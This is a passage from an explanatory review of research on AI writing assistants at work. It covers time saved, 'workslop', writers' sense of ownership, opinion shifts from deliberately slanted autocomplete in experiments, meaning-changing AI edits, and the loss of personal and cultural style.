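Support agents at the software company used the time they saved to handle more chats. In the offices, it is harder to tell where the saved time went. Dillon and colleagues found that regular Copilot users gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", which they defined only as blocks of at least half an hour in the working day without email activity. The users may have done better work in those hours, but they didn't complete more documents.

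Some of the time saved goes into editing the AI's drafts. In interviews for *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of generative AI in workplaces, one worker described asking for eight sentences on each newsletter story and cutting them down to two or three. Another moved every text into a word processor to adjust it to their own style. But in a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, described in the review *AI and jobs* (2025), most people who used ChatGPT for professional writing tasks submitted its text with few or no changes, after an average of three minutes' editing.

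Time spent correcting AI output may help explain why savings across whole jobs look small. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimated that AI saved an average of 1.9 per cent of the time across 156 work tasks. Ten of the tasks took longer with AI, including handling customer complaints. The results from customer support were better, but those workers had tools trained on their own company's chats. Someone who asks a general chatbot to answer a complaint has to explain the case first and then check that the reply fits it.

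Long drafts, like those in the phone study, also take up recipients' time. The newsletter editor who cut eight sentences to three saved her readers time, but a study that timed only her would show the editing as lost time.

AI can also save the other person work. At Alibaba, customers whose support worker used the tool wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures, probably because the worker had already identified the problem. On average, these customers were no more likely to contact support again about the same problem, so there is no sign that saying less harmed them.

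AI can also waste time by producing "workslop", work that looks finished but lacks substance. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) lists emails, memos and reports as examples. BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 desk workers in the United States. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40 per cent had received workslop in the previous month, and they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case. Just over half of those surveyed admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level.

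These figures are evidence that recipients notice the problem, but a poor measure of its size. People estimated their own lost time and had to guess which work came from AI. The survey also covered only AI work that was defined as bad. It left out the time people lose to bad work that colleagues write themselves and the time they save when a colleague's AI-assisted message is clearer than usual, so it can't show whether recipients lose time overall.

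Some senders rely on the recipient to check the text. One worker interviewed for *Context Collapse* was sure that the customer reads each text and looks for serious problems. The worker added that customers could ask for a revision but rarely did. The small number of requests may mean that the texts were good, or that customers fixed the problems themselves or didn't notice them.

### Feeling productive and feeling accomplished

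Another measure is how productive people feel, which can differ from how accomplished they feel. Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues (2024), in *If the Machine Is As Good As Me*, asked 21 young professionals in a master's-level programme to keep a diary for two weeks while they produced an industry report. Participants used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In the 86 entries from days when they used ChatGPT, they rated themselves highly productive in 65 per cent but highly accomplished in only 35 per cent.

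One participant was pleased at first to have three pages of text after half an hour, but then wondered what they had contributed: "I just wrote a question. And I then copied the text." They felt they had to redo it, and said that redoing it gave them their sense of accomplishment. Other participants had complained in their diaries that correcting ChatGPT's output slowed them down, but in the interviews that followed they said it also made the work feel like theirs.

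Not everyone needed to rewrite the text. One participant felt accomplished when their fourth prompt produced exactly the right script, because they saw finding that prompt as the work. Another didn't care who came up with a good idea as long as they had it.

The two percentages cover only days with ChatGPT, so they don't show that people would have felt more accomplished without it. Only one diary entry was about writing an email, because the participants worked in the same building and had little need to write to each other. People may well care less about having written a routine email than a report. In customer support, AI's effect on mood seems to depend on the job. Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, found that AI made workers at a meal delivery company feel better if they only answered chats, but worse if they also worked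 in other channels.

### Messages handled and problems solved

Hours spent on email, the number of conversations answered and the length of a chat measure how quickly people get through their messages. Problems resolved per hour and the number of customers who return with the same problem come closer to measuring whether the messages helped, although some customers don't return because they have given up. The two kinds of measure can give different results. In the Alibaba experiment, chats got faster and customers were happier, but just as many came back.

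None of these field studies tested whether keeping people in control is inefficient, because everyone who had a tool was free to edit or ignore what it produced. Workers at the software company followed only 38 per cent of the suggestions and still resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. Those who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for those who followed the fewest. This is the best evidence here that overriding the AI reduces the gain, but the workers chose how often to follow it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Following suggestions was also more clearly associated with speed than with solving problems or satisfying customers.

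Measures of speed include the time a person spends changing a draft but not the trouble that the change prevents. Suppose the employee with the late report needs two minutes to add the missing figures to her draft. Without them, there is a one-in-five chance of a further exchange that takes her, her colleague and their manager five minutes each. The edit therefore prevents an average of three minutes of later work, one minute for each person. It saves the group one minute overall but takes the employee one minute more than it saves her, so a study that timed only her would find that control was inefficient.

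## Why accepting more AI text weakens the feeling of control and ownership

In the legislative and essay experiments, people who let an AI write more of their text felt less ownership of it, which measures of time saved don't capture. One explanation is that they typed less. But how people feel about a message also depends on how the AI's words sound, what they contributed before the AI wrote, and whether they see the AI as a tool or as someone else.

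In a think-aloud study and an online experiment for her Stanford dissertation, Hannah Mieczkowski (2022) found that people devise strategies to try to keep their agency when an AI system writes for them. The office workers in Wenker's experiment who retyped a suggested reply word for word seem to have been doing something similar. Mieczkowski also concluded that people probably care as much about feeling that a message is their own as about having agency over it.

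Two of her other findings help explain why accepting text has this effect. People saw the AI as a social actor and not as an extension of themselves. If the employee with the late report regards the assistant this way, she will see the words she accepts from it as someone else's. People also relied more on the AI when they lacked expertise in the topic, and Mieczkowski attributes their weaker feelings of agency and ownership to this reliance. It is hard to separate the effect of reliance from that of lacking expertise, though, because someone who knows little about a subject may feel less in charge of a message even without AI.

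### Asking for a promotion with a bold or a timid assistant

In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2023) tested whether the style of the suggestions matters. They had 738 people in the United States write an email asking their manager for a promotion. One group wrote without AI suggestions. The other two saw a suggestion of up to 20 words from GPT-4 whenever they paused, and could accept it one word at a time by pressing Tab. One of these groups saw assertive suggestions ("My compensation should reflect this"), and the other saw hesitant ones ("I certainly don't want to come across as ungrateful or discontented").

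People using either assistant wrote emails about two thirds longer than those written without one, and took about a sixth less time. The sentence suggestions in the legislative experiment did not reliably save time, but they came from an older model and were shown in menus of five.

The table compares the two assistants. In cells with a range, one end is the figure for men and the other is for everyone else.

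| | Hesitant suggestions | Assertive suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliance (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Felt a lot or a great deal of control while writing | 61% | 48–49% |
| Felt a lot or a great deal of control over the final message | 73–80% | 60–71% |
| Felt a lot or a great deal that the message was theirs | 54–56% | 41–44% |

People accepted more text from the assertive assistant and felt less control and ownership. Kadoma and colleagues had expected this assistant to suit men better than women and non-binary people, but about half of each group said it sounded like them.

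Three raters also scored the finished emails for assertiveness. Emails written with the assertive assistant were more assertive than those people wrote alone, and emails written with the hesitant assistant were less assertive. The people who felt more in control, those with the hesitant assistant, therefore sent weaker requests than people who wrote without help. Unless they wanted to sound timid, their sense of control was a poor guide to their actual influence.

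The experiment can't show how much either assistant reduced people's agency compared with writing alone, because the people who wrote alone didn't answer the questions about control and ownership.

### When reliance goes with lower agency

Kadoma and colleagues then looked for what might explain the differences in agency. They averaged each person's four answers about control and ownership into an agency score from 1 to 5. They also measured *inclusion*, the feeling that the assistant suits people like oneself, by averaging each person's answers on whether the assistant seemed made for people like them and whether it sounded like their own writing.

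They entered these scores into a linear regression, a formula that estimates how agency varies with each factor while the others stay the same. It covered 489 people who had an assistant. For participants who were not men, the terms that involve AI reliance are:

−3.451 × reliance + 0.666 × reliance × inclusion

The slope of agency on reliance is therefore −3.451 + 0.666 × inclusion. It is the predicted difference in agency between someone who took all of their text from the AI and someone who took none. If both rate inclusion at 1, the lowest score, the difference is −2.79 points, most of the scale's range. At the midpoint of 3 it is −1.45, and at 5 it is only −0.12. For men, each slope is 0.25 higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

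Few people accept all or none of the AI's text, so a smaller change is more realistic. If the AI's share of an email rises from a quarter to three quarters, the formula predicts a drop of 1.39 points for someone who feels the assistant is not for people like them, and 0.06 points for someone who feels it suits them perfectly.

Heavy reliance and low agency therefore went together mainly among people who felt that the assistant didn't suit them. We can't conclude that reliance lowered their agency, because the researchers randomised the assistant's style and not how much text people accepted. Someone who cared little about an imaginary promotion might, for that reason, have both kept pressing Tab and felt little ownership.

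Inclusion is even harder to interpret because people reported it after writing. A participant who was pleased with her email may have rated both the assistant and her own control generously. The questions also overlap, since the agency score includes whether the *message* sounded like the writer and the inclusion score includes whether the *assistant* did. These are almost the same question for someone who took nearly all of the text from the assistant, but separate questions for someone who ignored it. That overlap alone would make inclusion seem to protect agency more when people relied heavily on the assistant. Kadoma and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and they chose this formula from several because it fitted the data best.

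A firmer test would randomly give some people an assistant that writes more like them. Draxler and colleagues came close to this in their first postcard study. They trained GPT-3 on the writing of half the participants and falsely told the other half that they had done the same for them. People with the trained model rated its postcards as somewhat closer to their usual phrasing, but felt no more ownership than the other group. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect, so it is unclear whether personalisation would protect people's sense of ownership.

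### Why a more useful assistant can lower agency

In Kadoma and colleagues' results, feeling included goes with more agency, and relying on the assistant goes with less. An assistant that suits the writer should make her feel included, while one that suits the task is more useful, so she relies on it more. A perfect assistant would suit both, so the two effects would work against each other. The researchers leave open how developers should balance them.

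The style of the suggestions seems to matter at least as much as the amount of text people accept. People took 10 percentage points more of their text from the assertive assistant. At the midpoint of inclusion, where the slope is −1.45, that predicts a drop of about 0.15 points in agency. But the formula also predicts that people with the assertive assistant score 0.24 points lower than people who relied equally on the hesitant one. Perhaps assertive suggestions commit writers to a position they haven't chosen yet, leaving them less free than hesitant ones to decide what comes next. The researchers assumed that assertive suggestions would be more useful because promotion requests call for assertive language, but they didn't measure how useful people found either assistant.

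Other studies also find that ownership depends on more than the amount of AI text. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), earlier research found that people felt more ownership when they worked AI suggestions into a text by hand than when the software inserted them. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people who wrote longer prompts for a short story felt more ownership of it, even though the AI still wrote it. Their comments suggest that they thought more about what they wanted and often added plot details.

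Whether people write before or after the AI does may also matter. *PeerPen* (2026) studied people who used an AI tool to write supportive replies in online mental health communities. Several felt like proofreaders when the tool supplied the text and they edited it. One described the work as "about a 50-50 effort" and felt most secure in their ownership when they wrote a reply first and then had the tool strengthen it. If the employee with the late report first writes two blunt lines about the missing figures and then asks the AI for a more tactful version, she has still decided to mention the figures, even though most of the final words may be the AI's.

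Participants in *From Use to Oversight* mostly defined ownership as seeing their own ideas in the text or having done the writing themselves, and they often connected it with pride in the result. An assistant that supplies wording reduces how much of the writing people do, but it needn't replace their ideas, and it may help them produce a text they are prouder of. Accepting more AI text is therefore most likely to weaken the feeling of ownership in people who define it as doing the writing themselves.

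A loss of agency over one text may be part of a larger gain, as when the employee hands over an hour of routine mail to finish her report. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users and found that their habits depended on where they felt AI increased their agency.

### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

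In the AI Ghostwriter Effect, people sign texts that they don't feel are theirs. The postcard studies by Draxler and colleagues found only a weak link between people's feeling that they controlled a text and their feeling that it was theirs. In the first study, after the researchers accounted for the kind of AI help, people who rated their control 10 points higher on a 100-point scale rated their ownership about two points higher.

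The second study tested whether people treat human ghostwriters the same way as AI. GPT-3 wrote two postcards for each of the 96 participants, who were told that one was by an AI and the other by a ghostwriter called Sasha. Participants felt slightly more ownership when they believed that the AI had written the card. When they chose authors from a list, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited Sasha or a human. The correlation between feelings of ownership and crediting the writer was about as weak for Sasha (.26) as for the AI. So people's willingness to sign words that don't feel like theirs isn't limited to AI text, although they were somewhat more willing to leave the AI uncredited.

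The participants' reasons suggest why. Some saw the AI as a tool and compared it to Word or Google Docs, which nobody credits. One person who supported crediting a human ghostwriter asked, "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?" Others worried that the recipient might think the sender hadn't put much thought into the card. In the first study, 17 of the 30 participants said disclosing AI help should not be mandatory, but in the second, 59 of the 96 said it should be.

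These comments are hard to reconcile with Mieczkowski's finding that people see AI as a social actor. People may see AI as another party while its suggestions appear, then as a tool when they decide whom to credit. A sender can feel that the words came from elsewhere and still see no reason to credit the AI, because it has no feelings to hurt.

For this reason, researchers can't treat ownership ratings as a measure of responsibility. The employee may feel that "an oversight on my part" is the software's phrase, but if she signs the email, her manager will take it as her admission. A weak feeling of ownership could also lead her to check the text less carefully, although none of these experiments tested that.

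### Suggested words or reflective questions

An assistant can also help without supplying any text. *Supporting Without Taking Over* compared the two kinds of help in gratitude writing. The researchers randomly assigned 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing either a letter to someone they were grateful to or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. In each group, half the participants got suggestions from GPT-4o for continuing their sentences. The other half got questions from it in a side panel, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby, and wrote all the words themselves.

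People rated the inline suggestions as more usable and the overall experience as better. On the ownership slider from "Me" to "AI", people who had the questions claimed more of the text for themselves. These effects were small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the differences between people. The questions had no reliable advantage on similar sliders for control and for who took the lead, or on a separate questionnaire about how much the text felt like the writer's own. People can feel that a text is their own and still give the AI some of the credit.

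The ownership result is also less certain for messages than for private writing. Slider ratings differed reliably between the two kinds of help among people who wrote reflections, but not among those who wrote letters. Letter writers felt more in control than reflection writers and accepted fewer of the inline suggestions, an average of 12 per cent compared with 18 per cent for reflection writers. Perhaps people with a particular reader in mind know better what they want to say.

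People who accepted more inline suggestions tended to feel less control (a modest correlation of −.24 on the slider) and less ownership (a stronger correlation of −.43). These correlations don't show which came first, since a person who already feels detached from the exercise may accept more suggestions.

Accepting more suggestions was not reliably related to how well people thought the text expressed what they had intended. People who accepted more contributed less to the execution but didn't report less self-congruence. They could feel that the AI had written some of the text and still feel that it said what they meant. But this is their own judgment, and a suggestion may have changed what they thought they had intended.

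The two kinds of help also differed in timing. An inline suggestion appeared after about one second without typing, while a question appeared after 20 seconds or when the writer asked for one. Someone who kept typing and never asked could finish without seeing a question. In their comments, 15 per cent of the question group said they didn't need the assistant or barely used it, compared with 8 per cent of the inline suggestion group. The assistant was unavailable or never appeared, according to 16 per cent of the question group and 11 per cent of the inline suggestion group. So the questions may have preserved ownership partly because some people were effectively writing alone.

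The short delay also helps explain why the inline suggestions felt intrusive. About 13 per cent of the people who received suggestions said the suggestions interrupted their thinking, compared with 6 per cent of those who received questions. One person described having something in mind, "then boom, I am reading what it is writing". Suggestions might have interrupted fewer people if they had appeared after 20 seconds, and questions might have annoyed more people if they had appeared after one second. Researchers would need to use the same delay for both to separate the effect of the kind of help from the effect of its timing.

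Questions don't always protect agency. ResQ, the email system by Miura and colleagues, also asked questions, but they were multiple-choice and the software then wrote the email. It gave people the weakest sense of agency. In the gratitude study, the questions were open-ended and the participants wrote the text. Who writes the text therefore seems to matter more than whether the AI asks questions first.

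### Whether lost ownership matters for routine messages

People often don't want to own their routine messages. The 15 writers interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* cared less about ownership when a task was unimportant or they were short of time. One would let the AI do very little on an important project, but for an unimportant email "would give it almost all the work, honestly". Another was happy to let Gmail finish an email with "Yours sincerely", though they found it ironic to add those words by pressing Tab.

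The kind of writing also affected what they wanted to own. Those who wrote to convey information cared most about the ideas and were willing to let AI handle the wording, while fiction writers cared about the sentences. Most workplace email is closer to informational writing. If the employee decides what to say about the late report, she may lose little that she values by letting the software phrase it. In a condolence note, though, the effort of finding the words is part of what the sender offers.

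Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) found that leaders were more reluctant to delegate messages to an AI assistant about sensitive issues than about operational ones. Sensitive issues made them feel a greater need to show care and keep control.

A weaker sense of ownership didn't prevent people from benefiting, even in emotional writing. In the gratitude study, positive feelings increased more among people given inline suggestions than among those given questions. The researchers measured these feelings just before and after a single session, so it's unknown whether the difference lasted.

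The strongest evidence that ownership has practical consequences comes from a study of personal goals. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 people reflected in writing on their past year. Some then wrote three goals for themselves, while others received three goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals were better formed (more specific and easier to measure, for example), but people felt much less ownership of them and were less committed to them. Two weeks later, 72.8 per cent of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6 per cent of those who had received them. People with little confidence in their own abilities, who are also the most likely to want help, lost the most ownership.

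Chi and colleagues randomised who wrote the goals, so the drop in follow-through is good evidence that it matters who writes them. Their analysis suggests that lower ownership explains part of the drop, but this is less certain because they measured ownership and didn't randomise it.

Chi and colleagues contrast goals with emails and essays, which they say the writer is finished with once they are sent or submitted. That is true of a note confirming a meeting room, but many workplace emails contain a promise. If an employee sends an AI draft that promises her manager a report by Thursday, she has to remember the promise and keep it. Nobody appears to have tested whether people keep fewer of the promises that an AI worded for them. The result for goals suggests that they might, so even a routine-looking email can contain a sentence that the sender should write herself.

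## How suggestions and rewriting change a writer's opinions, content and personal style

People in the gratitude study who accepted more suggestions could still feel that the text said what they meant, even if the suggestions had changed what they meant. Researchers therefore can't rely on asking writers whether the software influenced them, so they compare what people write and think with and without it.

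### Suggestions with a hidden slant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply, in at least five sentences, to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for about half of these people and criticise it for the others. GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's own opinion once she had expressed it, so the researchers placed one instruction at the start and another just before her latest sentence.

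Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to +1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 in the direction of its suggestions. Haste explains part of this shift, which was 0.38 for people who finished in under 160 seconds but still 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes.

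The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant moved the average answer by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, which are small effects by the usual conventions. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who shared the assistant's view and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it called its suggestions unbalanced.

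*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by the same group, with 2,582 people in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with GPT-3.5 suggestions that favoured the tests. Those who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Others read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. Their views shifted less, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole effect.

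About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. Because this was their choice, they may have differed from the others from the start. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably began less keen on testing than average, which would have made a shift towards the assistant harder to detect.

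The second experiment fixed a weakness of the 2023 study, which had asked people what they used to think only after they had written. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a slanted GPT-4 assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while people without one did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

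Nobody knows how long the shifts last, because the researchers measured opinions soon after people wrote. The cause is also unknown. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the later work, gave Dolan three possible explanations: people may adjust their attitude to match what they have just written, they may infer their attitude from it, or the arguments they have just seen may come to mind more easily.

### Responding to suggestions instead of forming a point

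The interviews in *Reactive Writers* help explain how slanted suggestions get into the text. Nineteen people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that made slanted suggestions, then watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking at each moment.

First, the suggestion takes the writer's attention. It appears after a pause of a second or two, often while the writer is working out the next point. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", one participant said. Next, writers decide whether they agree with the suggestion, which takes less effort than thinking of something themselves. Their standard for agreement was often low. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Finally, writers make the suggestion their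 own by rewording it or adding an example from their life, usually without changing the main idea. One participant deleted "overall" from the assistant's claim that social media was good for society overall, which made the claim more cautious.

Suggestions could also influence people who rejected them. Two participants disliked the suggestions they saw and argued against them, so the assistant still affected what they wrote about.

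Participants felt firmly in control throughout because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant offered. The employee with the late report is in a similar position when the assistant suggests "an oversight on my part". She decides that it was partly an oversight and presses Tab to accept the phrase. Without the suggestion, she might have started by saying that her colleague sent the figures late.

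*Reactive Writers* also analysed logs from 1,291 of the sessions in the 2023 experiment. If a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or addiction, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were about four times as high. Counting only the text they wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Part of this link must arise because someone who begins a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. But the experiment assigned assistants at random, and people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote unaided, which is good evidence that the suggestions affected the choice of topics.

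People took about 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner because, as in the legislative study, judging the suggestions took up much of the time they saved on typing.

### Whether people simply agree with the suggestions

People may adopt suggestions because they already agree with them, in which case the software saves them from typing what they would have said anyway. The 2023 experiment provides evidence for this. People whose views matched the assistant's accepted more of its text, and one in four participants with an assistant accepted none.

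Prior agreement with the suggestions can't explain why randomly assigned groups ended up with different opinions, since each group should have started with about the same mix of views. But people can accept only the suggestions they agree with and still be influenced. Someone who thinks social media does both good and harm can agree with each of five critical sentences in a row, yet end up with a post that is more critical than she is. Many people seem to hold such mixed views, because those who wrote unaided argued in 28 per cent of their sentences that social media is both good and bad.

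A better objection is that the researchers slanted these assistants on purpose. 86 per cent of the complete sentences that the 2023 assistants suggested supported the intended side, and few commercial products would be so one-sided. Ordinary models are also biased, however. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help on 212 political issues and found strikingly similar biases across the models on most of them. A writer who switches to another company's assistant may therefore get much the same slant. But the experiments with strongly slanted assistants don't show how far an ordinary one moves people's opinions.

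Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the initial idea is his. This should keep the AI from influencing his choice of topic, but it can still change his point when it edits the text.

### Edits that change the meaning

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) examined how AI revision changes a finished draft. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments on each essay and the student's own revision. They then gave the drafts and comments to three AI models, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

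One student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". A model's grammar edit reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion but removed "perhaps". A student who glanced through the result for mistakes could easily miss these changes, because the sentence is still fluent and most of the words are the same.

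The researchers converted each essay into a set of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far it moved in revision. Students' own revisions shifted the essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in one direction, even when the instruction was to make minimal edits. Minimal edits also cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. The models changed the emotional language even more when they didn't see the expert's comments, so the comments can't be the main cause, though they may have encouraged some changes of substance.

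Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they liked. About half of the 55 had it generate much of the text. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher among these heavy users than among people who had no chatbot. The heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the others were with theirs.

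This part of the study is weaker evidence because people chose for themselves how heavily to use the chatbot. People with no strong opinion about money may be the most willing to let a chatbot write the essay. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without one, but the reason may be either how they used it or who they were.

### Measuring the loss of a personal style

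An edit that keeps every point can still remove the habits of wording and punctuation that distinguish one writer from another. Linguists call a person's own set of habits an *idiolect*. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measure how much of it survives a rewrite. They train a program on texts by known authors, then test whether it can tell who wrote a new message, before and after an AI model has rewritten it. The *Idiolect Erasure Rate* (IER) is the difference:

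IER = accuracy on the original messages − accuracy on the rewritten messages

They used personal blogs, emails from the energy company Enron, and Reuters news articles, all written before modern generative AI. For the blogs, the program had to pick the author of each of 200 posts from 50 candidates, so random guessing would succeed 2 per cent of the time. It correctly identified the authors of 81.5 per cent of the original posts, and 15 per cent after an AI model had rewritten the posts to be clear and professional. The IER is the difference, 66.5 percentage points.

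| | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after rewriting | IER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 |
| Workplace email | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 |
| News articles | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 |

The tiny fall for news could be due to chance. Each journalist covered a particular subject, so the program could still identify them by topic even if their style had changed.

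These figures come from LUAR, a neural network designed to recognise authors. A simpler program, which counts short sequences of letters and words, lost less, dropping 38.5 points on blogs, 28.7 on email and 10.0 on news. The IER therefore depends on the program as well as the assistant, and rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same program.

Correcting only grammar and spelling did much less damage. The simpler program's accuracy fell by 5.0 points on blogs and 3.7 on email, though the email drop could be due to chance. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice helped the simpler program recognise authors, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to do so. An employee who wants to keep her style would do better to ask for corrections than for a rewrite that sounds like her.

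The main rewriting model was very small, with 1.5 billion parameters, but two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, had similar effects. Lost signatures did not fully explain the result for email. When Malik and Awan removed names and quoted text from the emails, the program recognised fewer of the originals, but rewriting still lowered its score by 39 points.

The IER measures recognition by software, and nobody has run the same test with people who know the author. A friend also knows what the writer has been doing lately and what she finds funny, and the news result suggests that content can identify an author after her style has gone. A friend might also notice that a message sounds wrong in a way that no program detects. In addition, the program learned only from unedited texts. If it had also learned from each author's rewritten messages, it might have found differences between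 them that it missed. Some differences do survive rewriting. When the program could pool several rewritten posts by each of 20 bloggers, it identified about half of the bloggers, compared with all of them when it had eight original posts from each.

The IER measures how much of a writer's style is lost, but not which habits change. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) examines those habits in 300 personal stories rewritten by three models from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). All three models changed 13 features of style in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31 per cent and first-person pronouns by 9 per cent, while commas rose by 67 per cent. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 per cent. One writer's "I'm absolutely broken" became "Even so, I am absolutely broken".

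Rewriting also changed how people explained themselves. The rewritten stories had fewer words such as "because" and more phrases such as "looking back", so the narrators seemed to have come to terms with events that were still painful in the originals.

It made little difference whether van Nuenen asked the models to "improve" a story or just "rewrite" it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third. That request was better at stopping the models from adding things, such as emotional words, than from removing things, such as first-person pronouns.

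Losing a recognisable style can also be an advantage. Someone who reports misconduct anonymously may not want her employer to identify her by comparing the report with her old emails. Researchers studied how people could disguise their writing for such purposes before generative AI, and a rewriting tool now does much of this in seconds. Malik and Awan acknowledge the benefit to privacy but add that heavily rewritten text may also escape programs that detect AI writing, so a reader might not be able to tell who wrote it or that AI was involved.

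When AI rewriting removes a writer's personal style, it matters for her agency whether she wanted that. A whistleblower who runs her report through a chatbot to hide her style is using the software for her own ends. Someone who asks for a clearer birthday message to her sister probably isn't trying to remove her style from it.

### Convergence between cultures

A person's writing style also reflects where they come from. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half got short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

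The researchers scored how similar the Indian and American texts on each subject were, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match in meaning. The average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The researchers also trained a program to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent when people had suggestions, and from 82.9 to 60 per cent for the emails alone. Since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian, a program that labelled every email "Indian" would have been right 55 per cent of the time, so the emails written with suggestions contained little that the program could use to tell the two groups apart.

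The suggestions changed some of the content. The assistant's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. None of the Indian participants who wrote without suggestions chose sushi, but three of the 36 who had suggestions did. These numbers are too small to prove much, and most people ignored the first suggestion and typed what they liked. The descriptions show the change more clearly. One person who wrote unaided about the Hindu festival of Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family. Another, who had suggestions, described lamps and fireworks but ended by calling it a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any festival.

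Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence. The assistant reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups, and the reduction for Indian writers could have been due to chance. But the evidence that writing became more alike is stronger than the evidence that it became more Western. Suggestions also made Americans write more like one another. To test which group moved more towards the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had suggestions in one country with people who wrote unaided in the other. Indian writers moved 0.22 standard deviations towards unaided American writing, and American writers moved 0.12 towards unaided Indian writing. The researchers expected Indian writers to move more, but both effects are small. In the emails, the two groups may have converged simply because they accepted the same stock phrases.

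Indian participants took an average of 53 per cent of their text from the assistant, compared with 42 per cent for Americans, and had to modify its suggestions in slightly more of the tasks. Both groups finished about a third faster with suggestions, so the Indian participants used more of the assistant's text without a greater gain in speed.

### How readers picture the writer

Readers form an impression of a writer from her style, so changing the style can change that impression. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this with political opinions in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the UK each responded to three propositions on subjects such as immigration and climate policy. For each proposition, they rated how far they agreed, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT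 then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs and their authors without knowing that AI was involved.

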